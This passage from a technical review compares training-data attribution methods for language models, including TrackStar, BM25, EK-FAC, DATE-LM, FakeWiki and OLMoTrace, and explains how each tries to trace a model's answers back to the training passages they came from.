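The random matrix P compresses the gradients, which would otherwise fill about 12 million terabytes for the whole corpus. Chang and colleagues group the model's layers into eight blocks and separate the attention weights from the multilayer-perceptron weights in each, which gives 16 large matrices of gradients. They multiply each matrix by a random matrix on either side to shrink it to 64 by 64, leaving 65,536 numbers in total. As in TRAK, the compression roughly preserves dot products. It also doesn't depend on the query, so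 the same compressed gradients can be reused for every later search, which wasn't possible with Grosse and colleagues' method of compressing the queries.

R stands in for the Hessian. It records the directions in which the compressed gradients are usually large, and multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks those directions. When Chang and colleagues computed R from training passages alone, as TRAK does, many top results merely imitated the template of the question. They therefore mixed in a second matrix, computed from the queries:

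$$R=\lambda R_{\text{queries}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{passages}}$$

The 5,415 queries share fewer than a hundred templates, so gradient features that come from a template are large in $R_{\text{queries}}$ and the mixture downweights them. The remaining features are more specific to the individual fact. For C4, λ is 0.99, which downweights roughly 1,000 of the 65,536 directions. As a side effect, a passage's score for one fact depends on which other facts are queried.

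Finally, the method scales both lists to length 1, so their dot product is a cosine.

### Storage and computing time

At four bytes per number, 365 million lists of 65,536 numbers fill 87 terabytes. Accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model was still rising at this length, so longer lists would have helped, but Chang and colleagues didn't have enough memory for them. Accuracy had begun to level off for two smaller models. Many current models train on trillions of tokens, and a corpus a hundred times the size of C4 would need 8.7 petabytes with lists of the same length.

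Building the index takes a forward and a backward pass through the model for every passage, about as much computation as one of the model's two epochs of training. Once the index exists, a query needs about 24 trillion multiplications. A modern graphics processor can do those in seconds, so reading 87 terabytes from storage probably takes longer than the arithmetic.

Using more recent software, Liu and colleagues ran K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, with compressed gradients on four H200 processors. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the software processed 92 sequences of 512 tokens per second, so a corpus of 160 billion tokens would take 39 days. With a 110-billion-parameter model, the speed fell to 5.9 sequences per second, and the same corpus would take about 20 months. These times are extrapolated from runs on 512 sequences, but they suggest that a company that can afford to pretrain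 a model can also afford to index its data.

### One more training step

Retraining the model without each retrieved passage was out of the question, so Chang and colleagues measured the effect of adding a passage instead. They took the finished model, kept the pretraining settings, and trained it for one further step on a single retrieved passage z. The tail-patch score is the resulting change in the probability of the answer y given the prompt x:

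$$p_{\theta+\Delta(z)}(y\mid x)-p_{\theta}(y\mid x)$$

Here Δ(z) is the change in the parameters from that one step. If the answer's probability rises from 40% to 42%, the passage scores +2%. The published figures are averages of this score over the top ten passages for each query, then over all queries.

They also checked whether the retrieved passages state the fact, using mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and recall@10, which here means the share of facts stated by at least one of the top ten passages. C4 has no labels for this, so they used a separate language model with 11 billion parameters to classify whether any three-sentence window in each passage supported the fact.

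A smaller test used 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts with labels from TREx, the source of the FTRACE benchmark. Each fact has 2.5 labelled sentences on average. The model had trained on C4, not on this collection, so the Wikipedia test measures which sentences would move the model rather than which ones taught it. Chang and colleagues used it to try out the corrections one at a time:

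| Version of the score, Wikipedia test | MRR | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of compressed gradients | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| Scaled to unit length | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| Unit length and optimiser correction | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| Unit length and R from passages | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| Unit length and both corrections | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar (R also from queries) | 0.365 | +0.90% |

Scaling gradients to unit length helped most. It mattered even more on the full corpus, where long irrelevant passages dominated the results without it because their gradients are long. The optimiser correction and R largely duplicate each other, which makes sense because both estimate curvature from the typical size of gradients. Adding the queries to R raised MRR considerably but hardly changed the tail-patch score.

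Scaling gradients to unit length improves the tail-patch score, which is surprising because a passage with a long gradient should move the model further. Chang and colleagues conclude that the corrections remove noise. The optimiser may also contribute. Adafactor normally caps the size of an update, so a long gradient doesn't produce a correspondingly long step.

### The results

| Method | C4, MRR | C4, recall@10 | C4, tail-patch | Wikipedia, MRR | Wikipedia, tail-patch |
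|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% | 0.620 | +0.31% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| TrackStar without R | 0.252 | 0.393 | +1.95% | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| Also without unit length | 0.003 | 0.015 | +0.04% | – | – |
| TRAK | – | – | – | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Labelled sentences | – | – | – | – | +0.52% |

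For just over half of the facts, TrackStar ranked a passage that states the fact in its top ten out of 365 million. BM25 did so for 85% without access to the model, though TrackStar's result is still impressive for a method that only compares gradients. Gecko, which compares embeddings from a model other than the one being traced, did nearly as well as BM25. TrackStar did best on the tail-patch score, where its passages raised the answer's probability two and a half times as much as BM25's.

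Even the labelled sentences in the Wikipedia test changed the model less (+0.52%) than the examples TrackStar retrieved (+0.90%). This result agrees with TRAK's removal experiment and held for two other sets of question templates.

The paper's appendix breaks this gap down by whether the model already answered correctly. For facts it got right, a step on a labelled sentence added 0.32% and a step on one of TrackStar's picks added 0.69%. For facts it got wrong, the figures were 1.10% and 1.42%. So a plain statement of the fact works almost as well as TrackStar's choice when the model hasn't learned the fact yet, and much of the shortfall in the average comes from facts it already knows.

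### Why TRAK collapsed

TRAK's score depended on how many sentences it had to search. With about 300 distractors per query, as in the FTRACE tests, Chang and colleagues measured an MRR of 0.401, close to the 0.42 that Park and colleagues had reported. When TRAK searched all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR was 0.001. Any method should do worse in a larger search, but TrackStar's MRR was still 0.365 when it searched the same 19.6 million sentences.

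Chang and colleagues attribute TRAK's poor results to two features. TRAK doesn't scale gradients to unit length, and it uses the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct token. The ordinary loss gradient has an extra factor of 1 − p, which shrinks it for tokens the model predicts easily. TRAK applies this factor only once per passage, using the average p, so easy tokens keep far too much weight. Applying it to each token separately raised MRR from 0.001 to 0.122.

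*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* found the opposite in a smaller setting. Its experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on invented facts. The model had learned to predict the tokens that state each fact, so those tokens were often among the easy ones. Leaving out the factor of 1 − p gave them more weight. This change, combined with counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, raised TrackStar's recall by 35 percentage points.

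Both results may be right. In a small set of documents about invented facts, many of the easy tokens matter to some query. In web text, most easy tokens are probably word endings and stock phrases, which would outweigh the rest if given full weight. Neither paper tests this, so it is unclear whether the improvement would hold in a full pretraining corpus.

### Influential passages that do not state the fact

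Many of TrackStar's top passages don't state the fact, and Chang and colleagues looked at what they contain instead:

| Query and answer | Passage that TrackStar ranked first | Apparent link |
|---|---|---|
| Alemayehu Shumye died in: Addis Ababa | Biography of the political scientist Alemayehu G. Mariam | Shared first name |
| Lars Johansson speaks: Swedish | Family record of Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849 | Similar name |
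| Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney | A page saying that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw | Same relation |
| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language: Dutch | A record of his birth in Amsterdam | One step of inference |
| Cadillac was formed in: Detroit | An announcement for a comics podcast | None |

A model that has read little or nothing about Alemayehu Shumye can still guess from his first name that he was Ethiopian, and so that he probably died in Addis Ababa. Texts about other people called Alemayehu would support that guess, so it is easy to see how shared names influence a model's answers. Such partial matches were more common for rarer facts.

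Passages can also influence a model by teaching it to guess common answers. "English" is often the right answer to a question about a language, and any text that mentions English may strengthen the habit of guessing it. Of the passages TrackStar ranked in the top ten for each query, 62% contained at least part of the answer. This figure can't show how much the habit matters, because the query's gradient comes from the answer's tokens, and a passage with the same tokens is likely to have a similar gradient anyway.

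The share of top-ranked passages that state the fact depends on how often the fact appears. For facts whose subject and object occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of the subject's or object's name. The share stating the fact was lower for facts with more than 10,000 such passages. Some of those queries are defective, such as one asking which country "City" is in. Saturation may explain the poor results on others, since the model learns very common facts early. For the query about the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

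The podcast announcement is probably noise. Chang and colleagues noticed that irrelevant results tend to be long or repetitive, and they suspect that many weak resemblances in such a passage add up to a high score. One such passage repeats the notice "Sorry, this entry is only available in" followed by various lists of languages.

### Tracing wrong answers

Someone debugging a model would want to trace its mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter model got 1,592 of the 5,415 facts wrong, and Chang and colleagues ran TrackStar on its wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, the top ten passages included one that supports the wrong answer.

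In many cases, this exposed faults in the test rather than false statements in C4. The answer key gives Ricky Gervais's occupation as comedian and Victoria Park's location as Australia. The model answered "actor" and "United Kingdom", which are also true, and TrackStar found one passage describing Gervais as an actor and another about the Victoria Park in London.

Such passages made up only 7.1% of the retrieved text, and partial matches were much more common. The model's wrong answers usually seem to have been guesses based on a familiar name or a frequent answer. In those cases there is no bad page to delete, so a developer would have to add text about the subject or train the model to decline to answer.

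### Larger models

Chang and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test with models of 154 million and 1 billion parameters. TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and, for each model, during pretraining. They infer that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact and less on text that only hints at it. Grosse and colleagues had seen a similar shift, with larger models drawing on passages related in meaning rather than in wording.

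The trend is only suggestive, because it comes from three models in one family, and it concerns only how often the top results state the fact. In the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, TrackStar's picks still affected the answer more than the labelled sentences did. The two kinds of passage were therefore still distinct at that size, and the trend is not enough evidence to assume that they coincide in a model ten times larger.

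### How far to trust the measures

The tail-patch score measures what a finished model can still learn from a passage, which may differ from what it learned from that passage during training. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper without new experiments. A text that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it, while a text that had no effect early on may become useful later. The breakdown by right and wrong answers fits their argument. Labelled sentences score low on facts the model gets right, perhaps because it has already learned what it could from similar sentences.

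The score also favors gradient methods by construction. The effect of one small training step is approximately the dot product of the query's gradient with the passage's rescaled gradient, and TrackStar starts from those same two gradients. BM25 lacks this advantage. TrackStar's win therefore shows that its approximations still work after compression and in an enormous search, which was far from certain given TRAK's results. The win is weaker evidence that TrackStar finds the passages from which the model originally learned the fact.

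The score also does not penalise side effects. A page that repeats the word "English" could raise the probability of that answer for every question about a language and still count as a good result for a query whose answer is English.

The C4 figures for MRR and recall depend on the language model that graded the passages. People checked 100 passages it had accepted and 100 it had rejected, and found error rates of 13% and 11%. In just over half of these errors, the passage implied the fact without quite stating it. The grader rarely accepts unrelated passages, since the version of TrackStar without R and unit length, which retrieved mostly irrelevant text, got a recall of only 0.015. Its errors are probably concentrated in passages that mention both names. BM25 finds many of those, so its lead on C4 may be slightly overstated. But the lead is wide, and BM25 also leads on the Wikipedia test,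 which uses labels instead of the grader.

### Tests with retraining

Liu and colleagues have since checked TrackStar against the effect of actually removing training examples, in smaller experiments. They trained three models for one epoch on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. They compared the resulting changes in loss on unseen text with the scores from several attribution methods. The rank correlation for TrackStar was 0.52 on GPT-2, 0.33 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.37 on one with 7 billion. Their own implementation of AdamW-influence, a method that follows the training run, reached 0.76, 0.64 and 0.63 at a setting they could run on all three models.

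TrackStar's scores thus predict some of the effect of removing training examples, but they miss a lot of it. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival software library, and its queries were ordinary text rather than facts. It also covers only 16 training updates, whereas Chang and colleagues' model was trained for 187,000.

More exact methods don't yet scale. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, reached 0.83 on GPT-2 in the same comparison but ran out of memory on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Small edits, large models* (2026) applies both TrackStar and MAGIC to a set of 72 documents. It treats TrackStar's output as a measure of relevance and uses MAGIC, averaged over five training orders, to estimate what would happen if a document were absent.

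Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, come closer to testing fact tracing in pretraining. They trained a small GPT-2-type model from scratch on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and used multiple-choice questions to test which facts it had learned. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings of the question. They then deleted every sentence they could find that named both the subject and the object of one of those facts. They also deleted sentences that named only one of the two, unless the name was very common, and trained a second model on the remaining text.

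The first model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that appeared often enough in the text. The second model still got about 60% of those 660 right. Some sentences may have escaped the filter because they used an unusual form of a name. The multiple-choice format also allows good guesses, and deleting sentences about Warsaw removes a tempting wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Even so, the result extends what TRAK's removal test found in fine-tuning. A model can often answer a question about a fact without having read a sentence that states it.

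Deleting the sentences made the model fail on 261 facts, so those sentences must have mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues then tested whether attribution could find them among a sample of 5 million others, ranking sentences by how much more they supported the right answer than a wrong one. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind, but no more than 26% of any method's top ten sentences named both the subject and the object of the fact. For a second model, trained on out-of-copyright and openly licensed text, the best figure was 35%. They cite a similar result from Laura Ruis and colleagues, who applied EK-FAC to models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and found the supporting document among the top 500 for only 30 to 55% of facts.

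Two thirds of the top sentences from K-FAC on Wikipedia named just one of the two entities. Those may be real influences, because the deletion had also removed many such sentences and the experiment can't show which of them the model needed. Just over a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and these look like an artefact. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute them to scaling every gradient to unit length, which gives a single name in a very short text as much weight as a whole paragraph. The same correction removed long irrelevant passages from TrackStar's results on C4, but it favours short irrelevant ones when the candidates are sentences.

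## What happens when the test no longer rewards shared words?

On real facts, BM25 was better than any gradient method at giving a high rank to a passage that states the fact, both in the FTRACE tests and in TrackStar's search of C4. The right passages usually name the same people and places as the question, so shared wording may explain BM25's lead. Since 2025, researchers have built tests that remove some of this shared wording.

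### Swapped answers

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) present *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for tracing facts, finding harmful training examples and choosing training data. For fact tracing, they collected short factual prompts that share one of 20 answers, such as "piano" or "Microsoft". In half of the training examples for each answer, they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind. One altered example gives Canada instead of Italy as the country where caciocavallo cheese was created. They then added 3,000 unrelated facts and fine-tuned three models on the resulting 5,473 examples.

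The models then sometimes made the same swap on new prompts. When asked where Pietro Ferrero's life ended, a model answered "Canada". Each answer like this is a query, and the method must find the training examples with the same swap. Those examples don't have to mention Ferrero, so BM25 can match only the word "Canada" and bits of phrasing. The task tests whether a method can find planted examples that taught the model a wrong pattern, not whether it can find passages that state a fact.

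Jiao and colleagues also reran FTRACE on the same models, with 285 real facts and 6,708 training examples. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on both tests. LESS is a form of gradient similarity that compresses the gradients and corrects them for the optimiser.

| Method | Pythia-1B, FTRACE | Pythia-1B, swapped | Llama 3.1 8B, FTRACE | Llama 3.1 8B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.680 | 0.771 | 0.850 | 0.826 |
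| Similarity of hidden states | 0.231 | 0.790 | 0.500 | 0.965 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.111 | 0.768 | 0.010 | 0.303 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.350 | 0.836 | 0.465 | 0.970 |
| LESS | 0.273 | 0.772 | 0.010 | 0.991 |
| EK-FAC | 0.197 | 0.766 | – | – |

(BM25's score varies between models, though it never consults them, because the queries are only those that a model answered the same way five times.)

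BM25 lost its lead on the swapped answers because the other methods improved greatly. Its own score hardly fell, and on Pythia-1B it rose. The loss of shared words can't explain the other methods' improvement, but the two tests also differ in other ways. The swapped answers were false, so the models hadn't learned them in pretraining and the gradients hadn't shrunk through saturation. Each query also had many more correct sources (about 60 on average, judging by the size of the dataset, against ten for FTRACE), which makes a high MRR easier to reach.

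BM25's weakness is clearer in recall@50. On Pythia-1B it found 31% of the labelled sources in its top 50, while LESS found 50%. With about 60 sources for 50 places, a perfect ranking would reach about 80%. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because Pythia-1B picked up the swap on only 9% of the held-out prompts, or roughly 25 queries.

Removal tests favoured the gradient methods on both datasets. Jiao and colleagues deleted the top ten examples chosen by each method and retrained. Llama 3.1 8B still gave the swapped answer to 27% of the queries after they deleted BM25's picks, but to only 1% after they deleted gradient cosine's. On FTRACE, the same model got 29% of its answers right after they deleted LESS's picks, compared with 39% for BM25's, even though LESS had ranked almost none of the labelled sentences near the top (its MRR was 0.010). Park and colleagues saw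 the same pattern with TRAK. Neither study's removal test included a random deletion for comparison.

### One change at a time

DATE-LM and FTRACE differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of shared words. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* makes this objection to earlier benchmarks and introduces CATT, a benchmark that varies one property of the training data at a time.

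In the simpler of its two tasks, a model learns invented functions, each of which always returns a single invented value, whatever the input. The queries have the form "The output of f2(67) is", but the training documents, such as tutorials, cheat sheets and test files, never contain the phrase "the output of". A second version of the dataset adds one distractor for each document. The distractor copies the query's phrasing exactly and ends in the correct value for the query, but is about a different function.

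BM25 did well with and without the distractors because the function's name is so rare that it outweighs the entire copied phrase. The gradient methods had much lower recall, which is the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranks in its top N. TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, and with distractors it was close to zero throughout. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45 without distractors, and the other gradient methods stayed below 0.35. The number of different facts in the training data mattered less.

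So different phrasing alone does not make BM25 fail. It does poorly when the source lacks the query's rare names, as in DATE-LM, or spells them differently, as in FTRACE's invented facts. A passage that states a fact about someone nearly always names them, so BM25's advantage in finding such passages is not specific to FTRACE. An example that influences the model's answer need not name the person. In CATT, the documents that state a fact are also the influential ones, because the facts are invented and the model could have learned them only from those documents. Even there, BM25 beat the standard gradient methods.

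*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* traces the failure of those methods to two choices in how they score a document. First, they average over all the document's tokens, although only a few of them give the answer. Second, they use the usual loss, whose gradient has a factor of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor gives little weight to tokens that the model has learned to predict, including those that state the answer.

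The two corrections work far better together than separately. The paper tried them on the plain gradient dot product, with 50 documents per fact and distractors:

| Loss | All tokens | Top 10 tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds loss (drops the factor 1 − p) | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The log-odds loss moved one correct document from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12 on the harder task, which teaches rules for sorting objects into queues.

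Only the change of loss clearly helped outside CATT. At the largest deletion in the FTRACE-TREX removal test, the log-odds loss increased the fall in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With both changes, the fall grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product. But once the loss had changed, keeping only the top ten tokens raised or lowered the fall by at most six points. How many tokens to keep probably depends on how much of a document bears on the answer, and someone tracing a real model has no known answers to tune that number against. FTRACE-TREX is also a fine-tuning test, so these results don't settle the conflict with Chang and colleagues over the factor 1 − p.

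The other choice with a large effect is whether to scale gradients to equal length, as the cosine does. In DATE-LM, the cosine beat the raw dot product in nearly every comparison, and on Llama 3.1 8B it raised the MRR for swapped answers from 0.303 to 0.970. The evidence on using the Hessian is mixed. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian, was the best of the standard gradient methods in the FTRACE-TREX removal test. In DATE-LM's fact-tracing tests, however, it beat the cosine only in MRR for swapped answers on Llama 3.2 1B, where it took ten times as long to run.

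### Invented articles and decoys

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, return to the search for stating passages but try to make the wording an unreliable guide. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, consists of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented subjects, all written by language models. They also generated other versions of each article:

- paraphrases, which keep the facts but change the wording and structure
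- disguised versions, which hide the answers in an article on an unrelated topic, for instance as a pun or in a footnote
- decoys, which keep the subject's name and most of the wording but delete or alter the facts needed for the answers

They continued training nine models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these texts. They then asked each model five short questions per article and searched for the source of each response. A search succeeds if the original, a paraphrase or a disguised version appears in the top ten results, but not if only the decoy does.

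Li and colleagues asked each question plainly and in four altered forms. They report results by question form, not by article version, so the figures don't distinguish finding a paraphrase from finding the original. The table gives the share of successful searches, averaged over the nine models.

| Form of the question | Best of 11 search methods | SteerFuse | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
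| Many content words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play scenario | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by filler | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect or in several steps | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

Nine of the 11 search methods compare embeddings, mostly from off-the-shelf text models. The other two use MinHash, which estimates how much wording two texts share as a fraction of all the wording in both. MinHash succeeded in at most 0.5% of searches for any model and any form of question, but this is no evidence against BM25, because a question with a five-word answer can never be a large share of an article of several hundred words. BM25 doesn't have this problem and gives extra weight to invented names, so it would probably have done well on any plain question that names its subject.

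SteerFuse adds a signal from the traced model to a text-embedding search. To get this signal, it compares the output weights for the words of the response with the model's internal state as it processes a document. Combining the two signals gained only 2 points on average over the better one alone, and the text embeddings supplied about 96% of the gain. The internal signal helped most on questions with replaced words, where it contributed about 7.5 points.

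The trained scorer is a small network that learns to match responses with their sources. Li and colleagues trained it on 80% of the articles, with decoys among the wrong answers, and tested it on the rest. Most of the search methods had no such training for this task. The scorer could take text embeddings, the traced model's internal states or both as input. On plain questions, it did best with text embeddings alone. On questions with replaced words, it did more than three times as well with the internal states as with the text embeddings.

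The scorer's lead over the search methods was widest for the larger models. Between two Llama models tested on the altered questions, the lead grew mainly because the larger model's responses were harder to search with. The best search methods fell from 44.4% for the model with 1 billion parameters to 24.2% for the one with 8 billion, while the scorer rose only from 49.2% to 51.1%. Li and colleagues suggest a different reason, that larger models' internal states hold more information about sources.

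FakeWiki measures how well a method finds passages that state a fact. The models were trained further on the articles, and because the subjects are invented, a right answer very probably came from some version of the article. But the test doesn't show which version. Disguised articles count as correct sources even if the model learned nothing from a fact hidden in a pun. The experiments include no gradient method and no removal test, and Li and colleagues warn against reading a high rank as a causal claim.

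### One query and three texts

An invented example in the style of FakeWiki shows how the methods can differ. The question is "What fuel did Marrowick Lighthouse burn?" and the model answers "Seal oil". Three of the training texts are:

- Source: "Marrowick Lighthouse burned seal oil."
- Paraphrase: "The tower at Marrowick ran its lamp on fat from seals."
- Decoy: "Marrowick Lighthouse burned imported fuel."

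Suppose there are 10,000 texts, and that "Marrowick" occurs in 3 of them, "lighthouse" in 20, "seal" in 30, "fuel" in 100 and "oil" in 200. The simplified BM25 formula gives these words the weights 8.0, 6.2, 5.8, 4.6 and 3.9. If the search uses both the question and the answer, the source scores 23.9, the decoy 18.8 and the paraphrase 8.0, because the paraphrase shares only one word with the query. (The formula treats "seal" and "seals" as different words.) An article about some other lighthouse that burned oil would score 10.1 and outrank the paraphrase. If the search uses only the question, the source's score drops to 14.2 and the decoy ranks first.

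The ranks below are illustrative. The BM25 ranks follow from the assumed word counts, and the others are what one would expect from how each method works.

| Method | Source | Paraphrase | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, question and answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| BM25, question only | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Text embeddings | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient similarity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Scorer trained with decoys | 1 | 2 | 3 |

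Text embeddings would probably place all three texts close together, since they share a topic, and the decoy's wording is nearer to the question. In theory, gradient similarity should rank the decoy last, because a training step on the decoy makes "imported" more likely after "Marrowick Lighthouse burned" and "seal" less likely. The decoy's score could even be negative. In practice the order is less certain, because saturation could push the source below the paraphrase if the model has memorized the source. A removal test on the source alone might show no effect, because the model could still learn the answer from the paraphrase.

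Every row of this table would count as a success on FakeWiki, because the source is always in the top ten. FakeWiki's decoys mostly affect what ranks first. On plain questions to Mistral-7B, an embedding model called BGE put a correct version in the top five 40.4% of the time but ranked one first only 12.8% of the time. The trained scorer's rates were 73.1% for the top five and 59.6% for first place. Decoys may account for part of that difference.

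### Harmful examples and refusals

A training example can also resemble the query in style but teach the opposite behaviour. DATE-LM's task on toxic and biased data covers this case. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe exchanges into 10,000 harmless ones and fine-tuned models on the mixture. They used 10 to 30 other unsafe exchanges as queries and ranked the training examples by their average score across these queries. In a stricter version, they added about 100 exchanges in which the assistant refuses a toxic request.

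The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three sets of unsafe data. A random ranking would score about 0.01. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are language models trained to judge whether a text is unsafe, and they do not use the traced model.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| LESS on Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| Gradient cosine on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
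| Hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The refusals hardly affected the classifiers, but they greatly reduced the performance of attribution and hidden-state similarity. A refusal has the same kind of prompt as an unsafe example and many of the same words. A developer who deleted the top-ranked examples would therefore also delete some of the data that trains the model to refuse.

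The choice of query mattered even more. The queries were unsafe exchanges taken from the datasets, with their original responses. When Jiao and colleagues used Pythia-1B's own unsafe responses instead, gradient cosine's score fell from 1.000 to 0.003 on one of the three datasets, which is no better than chance. Someone investigating a deployed model usually starts from a response the model generated, so the scores in the table probably overstate how well the methods would work for that purpose.

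Deleting the 30 highest-ranked examples and retraining did make some models safer. When LESS ranked the examples, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's responses that got the worst rating fell from 40.7% to 22.7% on one dataset. However, the share was 32.0% when the same model was trained without any unsafe examples. Deleting fewer than a third of the unsafe examples shouldn't work better than leaving all of them out, so some of the improvement is probably noise.

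### Do methods with similar scores pick the same examples?

Two methods can score the same on a benchmark and still select different examples. On the swapped answers with Llama 3.1 8B, hidden states and gradient cosine had almost identical MRR (0.965 and 0.970) and recall@50 (0.625 and 0.626). But when Jiao and colleagues deleted each method's top ten examples and retrained, the model repeated the swap on 20% of the queries in one case and 1% in the other. Each query has about 60 correct sources, so both methods can rank correct sources at the top and have few in common.

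In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) directly measured agreement between methods. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets, one of them from DATE-LM, and used 12 methods to score 1,000 random training documents for each model and dataset. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings and shared words. Rank correlations between families were low, and the pattern changed little from model to model.

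They also tested, for random pairs of documents, how often one method's scores predicted which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family. Across families, only shared words and text embeddings predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy.

Plain gradient similarity and influence functions predicted each other well on these pairs, although their average rank correlation was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree about pairs while disagreeing about the ranking as a whole, and suggest that this explains why different families do equally well on benchmarks. That explanation is doubtful because their predictor uses only the difference between two scores, so it can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. An accuracy of 75% therefore means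 that the two methods put about three quarters of the pairs in the same order, or about three quarters in the opposite order. Either would be a fairly strong correlation for that query. The average can be near zero only if positive and negative correlations cancel across queries, which would mean that for some queries one method ranks high what the other ranks low.

Schoenegger and Roth read some of the closest matches by hand and found that BM25 often matched examples because they repeated the same instruction template. Methods based on gradients or internal states instead grouped examples by the kind of response, sometimes putting safety refusals next to statements of the model's knowledge cutoff. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing both methods from the same family when a quick one narrows down the candidates for a slower one. Grosse and colleagues used two different families, filtering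 passages by shared words and then ranking them by influence. If agreement between families is as low in pretraining data as in these fine-tuning sets, that filter may have discarded many of the passages that influence functions would have ranked highest.

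## Can sources be found without computing influence?

Gradient methods have to run the model on every training text, and BM25 is often better at finding a passage that states the fact. Some researchers have therefore stopped trying to measure influence. They search the training text for the answer's exact words, use a second language model to identify passages that support the answer, or train the model to cite its sources.

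### Matching the exact words

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, so anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and all of the model's training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including data from the last stages of training.

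The tool uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, a search can find a phrase by halving the list about 40 times. If the whole phrase doesn't occur, one of the two entries next to where it would be shares the longest possible opening with it. A single lookup at each token of the answer therefore finds the longest match that starts at that token.

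OLMoTrace keeps only matches that stay within one sentence and don't lie inside a longer match. It then multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long matches and rare words. It fetches up to ten documents for each remaining match, choosing at random if there are more. Finally, it merges overlapping matches, ranks the documents by BM25 against the prompt and answer together, and colours them by three levels of relevance.

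In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. The machine had 40 terabytes of disk and no graphics processors. TrackStar's gradient index needed 87 terabytes for about a thirtieth as much text. Ai2 has kept the tool in use and, in an announcement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, said that it also works with the newer Olmo 3 models.

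A human expert rated the relevance of the displayed documents on a scale from 0 to 3. With an early version of the tool, the first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o's ratings of the same documents averaged 1.73 and 1.28. Liu, Blanton and colleagues then used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the tool, which raised those averages to 1.82 and 1.50. The final version has no human ratings, and the tuning seems to have used the same 98 conversations as the evaluation, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

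The ratings measure how well a document matches the topic, not whether it supports a claim. For a question about the symptoms of breast cancer, a text about a side effect of its treatment would get a 2. GPT-4o gave 63% of the first documents a 2 or 3.

A match therefore supports only the claim that these words occur in this training document. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it. They do suggest using the tool for fact checking, since a user can open the original web page and judge it. The user has to read the page because the matching words could be part of a denial, such as a sentence that begins "it is a myth that".

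A match is also weak evidence that a document caused the output. The model would probably still produce a common phrase if any one of the ten displayed documents had been missing from its training data, and it may have put the phrase together from general patterns of the language.

Paraphrases cause the opposite problem, because an influential text may share no long phrase with the answer. Suppose a model answers "Marrowick Lighthouse burned seal oil", and the training data contains only the paraphrase about fat from seals and the decoy about imported fuel. The longest match is "Marrowick Lighthouse burned", which appears in the decoy, so OLMoTrace would display the decoy and miss the paraphrase.

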